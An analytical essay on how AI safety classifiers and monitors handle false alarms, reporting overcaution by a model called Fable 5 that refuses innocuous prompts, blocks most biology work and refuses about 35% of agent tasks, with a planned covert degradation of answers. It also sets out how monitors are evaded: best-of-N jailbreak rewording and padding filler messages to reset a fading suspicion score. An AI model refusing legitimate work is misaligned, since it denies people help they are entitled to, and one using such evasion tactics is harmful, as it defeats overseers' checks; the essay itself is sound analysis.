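In practice, false alarms cluster in certain conversations. Suppose a check runs on every turn of 10,000 harmless conversations, each 40 turns long, and wrongly flags an average of 0.1% of turns. It raises 400 false alarms. If they fall at random, they interrupt about 392 conversations, nearly all of them only once. Now suppose that 100 of the conversations are about viruses, and that the check wrongly flags a tenth of the turns in those and none in the rest. It still raises 400 false alarms, but they interrupt almost all of the 100 conversations about viruses, around four times each. The share of conversations interrupted falls from 3.9% to 1%, but a virologist can hardly finish a conversation about viruses.

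Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* describes two features that would produce this pattern. The checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of the user, files and search results, so a biologist's saved notes can trigger a flag regardless of what she types. A flagged request also stays in the conversation and can trigger another flag if the user switches back to Fable 5.

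This may be what happened to Mike Famulare, a research scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling. According to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*, he reported that the classifier flagged the first turn of essentially every session on his account, even when he typed "Hello".

Averages hide this kind of clustering. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from the newsletter The Batch, reports two sets of scores that the testing company Vals AI published for Fable 5. The first set let the weaker model answer whatever Fable 5 refused, and the second counted every refusal as a failure. Counting refusals as failures lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, but it lowered the score on GPQA Diamond, the set of hard science questions, from 93% to 56%.

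### About a hundred false alarms for each true one

Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is harmful, and a check that judges whole conversations catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. In ten million conversations, the check would catch 95 of the 100 harmful ones and wrongly flag about 10,000 harmless ones, or roughly 105 for each harmful one it caught. If a reviewer took five minutes on each flagged conversation, reviewing them all would take about 840 hours.

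Catching the other five harmful conversations would barely change the ratio of false alarms to correct flags. Cutting the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.01% would lower the ratio to about ten to one. But if the 0.1% rate applies to each turn and the conversations last 40 turns, the check flags about 390,000 harmless conversations. That is nearly 4,000 for each harmful one, even if the check catches every harmful conversation.

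How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. A hundred false alarms for each correct flag is acceptable if a flag only sends the text to a second classifier, but intolerable if it closes the user's account.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false alarms with Fable 5. At launch in June 2026, it said the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes correct flags as well as mistakes, so it is not a false positive rate. If each session had an independent 5% chance of being flagged, someone with ten sessions a week would have about a 40% chance of getting at least one flag.

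Some of these flags came from the safety margin, the probably harmless requests that Anthropic chose to block. Anthropic says that in cybersecurity this margin overlaps considerably with work such as scanning public systems and finding vulnerabilities that other tools can already find. The company expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction of them.

The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks. Anthropic argues that many jailbreaks are narrow, so a user who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only the low-risk requests in the margin. It counts the method that Amazon researchers found in June among these, because several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that flagged more harmless coding, even though, by its own account, the bypass exposed no unique capability.

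Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safety margin that blocked almost all biology requests, and said that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model's general release by weeks or months. For the August update, it rewrote the rules, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier on new examples. In Anthropic's tests, the update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%.

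If the new classifier catches nearly all the dangerous requests that the old one caught, about six in seven of the old biology fallbacks were unnecessary by Anthropic's current standard. The company says it verified that the classifier still generally triggers on harmful and dual-use research. But its announcement doesn't include catch rates from before and after the change, so outsiders can't tell whether more dangerous requests now get through. The 85% drop applies only to biology. If half of all fallbacks had been about biology, the total would have dropped by a little over 40%.

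Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 reports fewer false positives in cybersecurity than Fable 5 had at launch, though the safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those on Opus 5.

### Who paid for it

A patient asking about a blood test probably lost little, because a weaker but still capable model answered instead. Clinicians lost more, and Anthropic said the August update would let them get more help with clinical tasks. People who reached Fable 5 through another company's product might get no answer, because the API refuses a flagged request unless the developer has set up a fallback. Constantin (2026) writes in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* that some users also reported sessions stopping mid-task.

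Professional biologists gained least from the update. Their dual-use work stayed blocked, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was still not usable for professional biology research or drug development. Some of them also pay for refused requests, because Anthropic charges for those that its biology classifier blocks before the model has written anything. The charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards. It applies only in the categories where Anthropic has the fewest false positives, which do not include cybersecurity. Even where the average false-positive rate is low, the classifier can still block a toxicologist's work all day.

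AI researchers had a different complaint, about limits on requests that seemed aimed at building competing models. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that Anthropic had planned to make Fable 5's answers to such requests subtly worse without telling the user. After an outcry, it switched to a visible fallback within about a day. Pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* quotes Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic scientist, who complained that the restriction would hold back people who develop AI for cancer and Alzheimer's research.

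A hidden false alarm is worse than a visible one because the user can't appeal, rephrase the request or turn to another model. It can also spoil an experiment without the researcher knowing. Even visible fallbacks made Fable 5 hard to measure. The Batch reports that the model refused about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, and that each fallback was recorded in a separate log rather than in the answer.

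The margin was worth all this only if it prevented enough harm, and nobody has measured how much it prevented. Suppose it blocked a million harmless requests at a cost of $1 each in lost time. If the harm it guarded against would cost $1 trillion, a one-in-a-million reduction in the chance of that harm would justify the blocking. Anthropic's reasoning in biology is similar. But stakes this large can justify almost any amount of blocking, so the argument needs some evidence that the margin lowers the risk. The losses also include any treatments that blocked researchers might have developed.

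### Longer tasks, more chances to stop them

Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including defensive cybersecurity, tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and long-running agent tasks. It expected the checks to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted.

Long tasks are vulnerable to false alarms because every check is another chance for a mistake. If an agent takes 500 actions and a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of them, it would interrupt 39% of harmless tasks, assuming its mistakes are independent. Keeping that to 1% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.002% per action, fifty times lower. Each interruption is also more disruptive than in a chat because it can come hours into a task and because, through the API, OpenAI's monitor stops the task outright.

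### Why the cost of computing depends on the design

Suppose each turn of a conversation adds *L* tokens. A check that reads only the current exchange processes *L* tokens per turn, so over *n* turns it processes *nL*. If the check instead rereads the whole transcript at every turn, the total is:

*L* × (1 + 2 + … + *n*) = *L* × *n*(*n* + 1)/2

If a check rereads the whole conversation after every turn, doubling the conversation's length roughly quadruples the number of tokens it processes. With 500 tokens per turn, a 40-turn conversation contains 20,000 tokens, but the check processes 410,000 in total.

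Caching the computations on earlier text, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, avoids most of this repeated processing, because only the new text needs to be processed in full. The table assumes that reusing a stored token takes a tenth as much computation as processing a new one. It also includes a design in which the check processes the current exchange and a 300-token record of earlier turns.

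| What the check reads at every turn | 10 turns | 40 turns | 160 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current exchange | 5,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| Current exchange and a short record | 8,000 | 32,000 | 128,000 |
| Whole transcript, with caching | 7,250 | 59,000 | 716,000 |
| Whole transcript, without caching | 27,500 | 410,000 | 6,440,000 |

The figures are in tokens, with each cached token counted as a tenth of a token. Fable 5's launch price for customers was $10 per million input tokens. At that price, rereading the 160-turn conversation without caching would cost about $64, compared with 80 cents for reading each exchange once. An operator would have lower costs and would normally use a smaller model, but the ratio between the designs would be the same.

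Caching can slow the growth enough to make it acceptable, though some growth remains, as the last column shows. Anthropic cut the price of reusing already processed text by 75% with Fable 5.1, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). That cut would reduce the 716,000 in the table to 239,000.

If a classifier caches its earlier computations, the number of checks within an answer barely affects the computing required. Suppose a system checks each answer in 12 batches. Without caching, the classifier would reread the whole transcript for every batch and process nearly 240,000 tokens in turn 40 alone. With caching, it processes that turn's 500 new tokens once, whether it gives one score or twelve. It still has to relate each new token to the stored ones, so the work per token rises gradually as the conversation grows.

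A cache works only for the model that produced it. When Fable 5 passes a conversation to Opus, Opus has to process it from the beginning, and Anthropic gives the customer a credit for this. A separate monitor also needs its own cache. A probe avoids this duplication by reusing the chatbot's activations, which already depend on the whole transcript. In principle, it therefore has access to the history with almost no extra computation, but whether it would detect the pattern in Anna's case depends on its training.

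A cascade also saves compute, because a large model rereads the transcript only when a lighter check flags a turn. If the lighter check flags 5% of turns, the large model processes about 20,500 tokens over 40 turns, almost the same number as if it read every exchange once. But a lighter check that judges each turn alone would probably never flag the questions about Anna. Constant checking is practical with any of these designs, whereas having a large model reread everything from the start at every turn takes much more compute.

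### What each design has to keep

An operator that checks a single exchange can discard the text as soon as it has been scored. Checking the current conversation doesn't require long-term storage either, because each request usually includes the transcript so far. The operator needs to keep records after the conversation ends only if it wants to link that conversation to others. Vetting customers once also affects privacy, because the operator collects identity documents, contracts and client references.

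A monitor that links conversations to detect whether somebody is building a profile of Anna has to build one too, with her employer, her running club, her child's school and eventually her street. The operator could reduce the privacy risk by recording that a user had learned the name of a school without storing the name. The system would still need some way to recognise Anna in the next conversation, and she never agreed to any of this because she isn't the customer.

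OpenAI's safety summaries contain much less information, and OpenAI stores them only for a limited, unspecified period. But a summary can preserve a mistaken judgement about a person without the record of their words that a transcript would provide.

### The 30-day rule

From Fable 5's launch, Anthropic required all prompts and outputs on its most capable models to be kept for 30 days, including when customers used the models through other companies' cloud services. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that the change affected only organisations with zero data retention, under which the provider stores no prompts or outputs after processing them. Anthropic already kept consumers' conversations.

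The page gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker rewords one request hundreds of times and submits every version, expecting most to fail. If each has a 0.5% chance of success, 500 of them give a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. The strategy is obvious from the whole series but not from any single request. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, describes a real attack that also supports the argument, in which an AI agent targeted roughly 50 organisations and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

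By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access only through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter records each time they do. The company deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it.

False alarms therefore also reduce privacy. If every flag in the example of ten million conversations had this effect, about 10,000 harmless conversations could become open to human review and be stored longer, to find 95 harmful ones.

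Customers and analysts objected to the rule. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* (2026) pointed out that it overrode contracts promising zero retention and that customers could not opt out. Forrester also linked the 30-day retention period to a White House order on AI, and warned that safety monitoring was now close to "potential government visibility". That link seems weak, because Forrester itself describes the order as asking companies to share models before release, not customers' prompts. Storing conversations still creates some exposure, since a government can demand only data that exists. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known set of reasoning tests, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable 5 because Anthropic would have stored the secret test questions.

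### Monitoring data that the provider does not hold

Both companies responded by separating storage from monitoring. In August, OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. Either the customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted and the customer keeps the keys. Software looks for patterns across the conversations and sends OpenAI only the category and severity of a problem. The exception is images that may show child sexual abuse, which OpenAI keeps for manual review.

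Anthropic followed about two weeks later with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Anthropic says in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* that it designed the system with more than 100 customers, many of which found retention difficult under their industries' rules. The software analyses a rolling window of traffic in the customer's own cloud storage and sends any flags to the customer. The announcement doesn't give the length of the window. Anthropic doesn't charge for the service, but customers who use their own storage pay their cloud provider for that storage. A public beta began in November.

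The title of CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, which called this a reversal, overstates the change. In November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed a minimum of 30 days' retention as the default, including for the new Fable 5.2. Eligible business customers could temporarily use zero retention while they moved to the new system. These concessions are for organisations, and neither company's announcement offers the same choice to people with personal accounts.

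The new arrangement also has weaknesses. If the customer is misusing the system, the flag may go to the person responsible. An attacker who works through several customers' accounts would presumably be harder to detect, because each customer holds only part of the record.

Privacy can also make false alarms harder to fix. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic kept conversations partly to identify and reduce false positives. Under the new system, according to Pogorelec, Anthropic's staff cannot read the conversations, and the company does not use them to train its classifiers. A bank's security team can clear a mistaken flag itself, but unless it reports the mistake, Anthropic may not learn enough to prevent similar ones.

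## How long a decision should last once a check has fired

If a mistaken flag affects only one answer, the user loses that answer and the system judges the next message afresh, so nobody has to clear the flag. But an operator can also let a flag change the rest of the session or how the account is treated, and then the operator has to decide when the change ends.

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot how much insulin is fatal, a check flags the question, and the operator permanently puts her account under stricter rules. The system may still check every answer she receives, but it made the decision that affects her most only once, from a single message. This is a single-gate check, here working against the user. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to update remembered results applies to refusals as much as to approvals.

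A lasting flag is at least easier to correct than a lasting approval, because the nurse has good reason to complain if she knows about the flag and can reach somebody, while an attacker approved by mistake will keep quiet.

If a system discards each flag immediately, people can keep trying. A lasting flag protects by limiting the number of attempts. If a check misses 2% of attempts at a forbidden request, and the attempts are independent, someone who can retry freely has an even chance of success after about 35 attempts. If the operator closes their account after three flags, their chance falls to about 6%, and they would need twelve accounts to make all 35 attempts. OpenAI allows for retries when it tests Astra without its external safeguards. Given a budget of *n* attacks, the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them.

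### What current products do after an alarm

The fallback from Fable 5 lasts for the rest of the conversation by default. According to Anthropic, the app reruns the flagged request on an Opus model, tells the user, and leaves the model picker set to Opus, though the user can switch back at any time. Anthropic suggests editing the message before retrying because the flagged text can trigger the check again. Editing helps someone whose innocent wording caused the flag, but an attacker can also reword a message to try to get past the check.

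Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes "sticky routing" for developers who have set up the fallback in the API. After the classifier declines a request, later requests in the conversation go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. This is meant to avoid paying for attempts that the classifier would predictably decline again. The system recognises the conversation by a hash, a short code computed from its earlier text, so editing that text would presumably end the routing early.

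ChatGPT's safety routing lasts a much shorter time. OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) that it would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had chosen. Reasoning models work through a problem before answering, and OpenAI had found that they follow safety guidelines more consistently. Later that September, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that the system decides message by message and that any switch is temporary. Users could not turn the routing off, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, and The Decoder reported that a switch was obvious only if they asked the model. Fable 5's fallback lasts longer, but the user can see and reverse it.

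In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 the ability to end conversations in its consumer apps, as a last resort against persistent abuse or when a user asks for it. Once Claude ends a conversation, the user can't send more messages in it, but can immediately open a new one or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic developed the feature mainly in case the model has welfare that abuse could harm. Ending the conversation may be enough for that purpose, but it would hardly delay someone looking for dangerous information.

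OpenAI attaches some flags to the whole account. Astra refuses a broader range of cybersecurity requests from accounts that the company assesses as higher risk. OpenAI announced this on 1 September 2026, and its *Safety overview* (2026), published two days later, adds that the company trained the model to adjust its refusals in this way. Neither document explains how long an account stays in this group or how a user can get out of it.

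For GPT-5.6, OpenAI may run extra checks on every request from an account, whatever the subject, after the account sends a high volume of cybersecurity or biology requests that its systems flag as potentially risky. The user may have to wait longer for answers, or can retry with a faster, less capable model that doesn't use these checks. The extra checks stop when recent activity no longer meets the criteria and a temporary period has ended, but new risky activity extends that period.

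Age prediction also covers the whole account, though it doesn't depend on a single alarm. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system uses signals such as the general topics a user discusses and the times of day he uses the service. Its estimate can override the date of birth he gave and can change later. An adult can remove the teen protections by sending a selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside verification company, after which OpenAI stops predicting his age.

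When OpenAI is unsure of a user's age, it treats them as under 18, according to its *Building towards age prediction*. This makes mistakes about adults more likely, so adults need a reliable way to return to the adult version. *Our approach to age prediction* promised that they would always have a fast, simple way to do so. In practice, adults moved to the teen version by an updated prediction can verify their age at any time, but others have to check whether verification is available for their account.

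| Measure | What it affects | How long it lasts | How the user can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 fallback in Anthropic's apps | The flagged request and later replies in that conversation | The rest of the conversation, by default | Switch back, and edit the flagged message if necessary |
| Fable 5 fallback through the API, if enabled | Later requests in that conversation | About an hour | Wait, or ask the developer to change the setup |
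| ChatGPT safety routing, as described in September 2025 | One message | One message | No off switch |
| Claude ending a conversation | One conversation | Permanently | Start a new chat or edit an earlier message |
| Extra checks on GPT-5.6 | Possibly every request from the account | A temporary period, extended by new risky activity | Avoid further flags and wait |
| Astra's stricter refusals | Cybersecurity requests from the account | No published duration | No published route |
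| ChatGPT age prediction | The whole account | Until the prediction changes or the user verifies or turns 18 | Selfie or identity document, where available |

### Microsoft's turn limit on Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft began resetting conversations with its new Bing chatbot after a fixed number of turns, instead of monitoring them for trouble. The chatbot had made hostile and bizarre statements during long conversations, and Microsoft said very long sessions could confuse the underlying model. On 17 February the company limited each session to five turns and each user to 50 turns a day. After the fifth turn, users had to start a new topic, and the software cleared the earlier conversation. Four days later, Microsoft raised the limits to six turns a session and 60 a day.

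The cap needed no classifier, so it could not wrongly single anyone out, but it interrupted every long conversation, including harmless ones. It also erased the evidence in earlier turns. In Anna's case, the request for streets with house sales, which set off the whole-conversation check at turn 7, would become the second question of a new session. The only earlier question available to the check would be the user's question about the house move.

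### A score that fades

An operator can also make its checks stricter after a flag and relax them gradually. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* describes "enhanced safety filters", which make detection more sensitive. The company may apply them to users who repeatedly break its rules, and it removes them after a period with few or no violations.

Suppose the ordinary threshold is 0.7 and the stricter one is 0.5. A request that scores 0.6 normally goes through but is blocked after a flag. One that scores 0.1 goes through either way, so the user keeps most of the service.

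To decide how long the stricter threshold applies, the operator can keep a separate suspicion score for each user. Say that a flag adds 0.5, the score halves over every five harmless turns, and the stricter threshold applies while the score is above 0.2. Starting from zero, the score after one flag and *n* harmless turns is:

*s* = 0.5 × 2^(−*n*/5)

| Harmless turns since the flag | Suspicion score | Rules for the next turn |
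|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | Stricter |
| 3 | 0.33 | Stricter |
| 5 | 0.25 | Stricter |
| 6 | 0.22 | Stricter |
| 7 | 0.19 | Normal |

Normal service returns on the eighth turn after the flag. If the user triggers a second flag after five harmless turns, the score rises from 0.25 to 0.75 and then takes ten harmless turns to fall back below 0.2. Repeated flags therefore have a longer effect than the short inconvenience caused by one mistake.

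Someone who knows the rule can exploit it by sending ten harmless messages, such as requests for cake recipes, between attempts. The score would then be below 0.2 before each attempt, so every attempt would face only the ordinary threshold. Making 35 attempts this way would take 375 turns, which is tedious by hand but easy for a program.

The operator could make the score halve every day instead of every five turns, so that sending filler messages no longer lowered it. Spacing 35 attempts in the same way would then take about two months. But a harmless user would have to wait about 32 hours after a mistaken flag, even with an urgent deadline. The score must also be tied to the account, because a session's score disappears when the user starts a new session.

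### Expiry dates and human review

A fixed expiry date is easier to explain than a fading score. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a seven-day loss of API access to the company's most capable cybersecurity models when suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. Customers who want access back sooner can contact support. Users can plan around a fixed period, but attackers can too, and a mistaken flag restricts access for as long as a correct one unless somebody reviews it.

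Human review can correct such mistakes, but it takes too long to use for every flag. Operators can save reviewers' time by letting software handle brief interventions and asking people to approve the lasting ones. OpenAI does something like this when a business customer gives it a separate identifier for each end user. OpenAI may cut off a particular user's access to these models, but only after human review and warnings.

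A mistaken flag may be impossible to correct if it remains after the operator deletes the conversation that caused it, because a reviewer can do little without the text.

### When earlier flags are worth remembering

An earlier flag can be good evidence about the next request. Suppose one user in 1,000 is hostile, and on any given day a check flags 10% of hostile users and 0.1% of harmless ones. Then about one in eleven flagged users is hostile. If a user is flagged a second time, independently of the first, the chance that they are hostile rises to about 91%. Closing accounts after one flag would therefore mostly punish harmless people, unlike closing them after two.

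The second flag is much weaker evidence if false alarms cluster, as they do for people who work on viruses. If a harmless user who has received one flag also has a 10% chance of another, the second flag adds no evidence, and the chance that the user is harmful stays at one in eleven. The operator has to know whether repeated flags come from repeated attempts or from harmless questions about the same subject. A reworded version of a refused request is stronger evidence than another question about the user's ordinary work.

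Keeping a record of attempts also gives the operator time to respond to new attacks. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said it aimed to make any remaining universal jailbreaks slow and costly enough to detect and stop before anyone used them at scale. Without a record of failed attempts, the operator would have much less warning. A user's history can also help them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* mentions "account trust signals" as part of the company's effort to block fewer legitimate requests.

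Distress is another reason for a system to remember earlier turns. Someone may write that he sees no point in going on, then talk about football for seven turns. Under the fading score above, the system would go back to responding normally, although talking about football is no evidence that the danger has passed. In such cases, the score should fall more slowly or depend on signs that he has found support. OpenAI's safety summaries keep this kind of context between conversations for a limited time.

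How the operator uses the record of a fired check matters as much as how long it keeps that record. Locking out a person in crisis could leave them worse off, so Anthropic directs Claude not to end conversations when someone may be at imminent risk of harming themselves or others. Routing a message to a better-suited model also avoids a lockout, but a router that works message by message would need to read earlier turns to detect when they make an ordinary question dangerous.

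### Mistakes, shared accounts and appeals

The longer a flag lasts, the more each false alarm costs. Take the earlier example of a check that wrongly flags 0.1% of turns in harmless 40-turn conversations:

- If a flag affects one answer, 0.1% of answers suffer.
- With the fading score above, about 0.7% do.
- If a flag lasts for the rest of the conversation, about 2% do.
- If one flag changes the account permanently, almost everyone who has such a conversation every working day will be under the stricter rules within a year.

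The harm to the affected answers depends on which safety measure the check triggers. A slight delay is tolerable on 2% of turns, but a refusal might not be.

Shared accounts cause mistakes even if every flag is correct. If a parent and a child use the same ChatGPT account, no single age category suits both. In a business, the operator may not know which person sent a request. OpenAI warns API customers that their whole organisation can lose access over suspicious cybersecurity activity if they don't supply separate identifiers for their users. One person could then cause everyone who uses a company's customer-service chatbot to lose it.

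Separate identifiers solve that problem but can create another. According to OpenAI's *Safety checks*, which concerns biological and chemical risks, the company blocks an identifier completely after a high-confidence violation and "cannot currently unblock" it. The customer is supposed to stop the blocked user from opening a new account. A determined attacker might still open one, and an honest user blocked by mistake might spend weeks asking the wrong company for help.

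Appeals are supposed to catch such errors. Anthropic reports that it banned 690,000 accounts in the first half of 2025, received 35,000 appeals and overturned about 1,000 bans, or about 3% of those appealed. If bans that nobody appealed were wrong just as often, about 20,000 bans would have been mistaken. The true number could be much lower, because people who know they broke the rules may not bother to appeal. It could also be higher if reviewers upheld mistaken bans or innocent users gave up.

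The time an appeal takes also matters. Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* says that replies are taking longer than normal, and that members in good standing can lose access to an organisation that Anthropic has put on hold, though they can ask for a review. A slow appeal is nearly useless against a short restriction, which may end before anyone reads the appeal. A permanent ban needs a much more reliable process.

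Individual complaints show what an error is like for the person affected, but not how common errors are. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a customer reports having used the company's coding tool only for ordinary web pages before receiving the warning. Outsiders can't check the account's history, so they can't tell whether the warning was mistaken.

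### What happens to users afterwards

Most of the published evidence is about the systems rather than the people using them. For example, OpenAI used simulated conversations to test how ChatGPT uses earlier context, so the results don't show whether people in distress were more likely to contact a friend or a doctor, or less likely to hurt themselves.

Anthropic's fallback rates and ban figures have a similar limit. They cover interventions and successful appeals, but not the attacks prevented, the work harmless users abandoned, or the people who moved to another chatbot after a refusal. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports comparing different flag durations in these accounts, so their choices rest mainly on judgement about the risks.

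An operator could test how long low-risk flags should last by randomly setting some to expire after one answer and others after ten turns. It could then compare how many users in each group eventually obtained forbidden help and how many gave up on harmless tasks. For people in crisis, withholding protection at random would be much harder to justify, and the operator would seldom learn what happened after the conversation ended. Following up with users who consent could fill part of that gap, though the people at greatest risk might be the least likely to reply.
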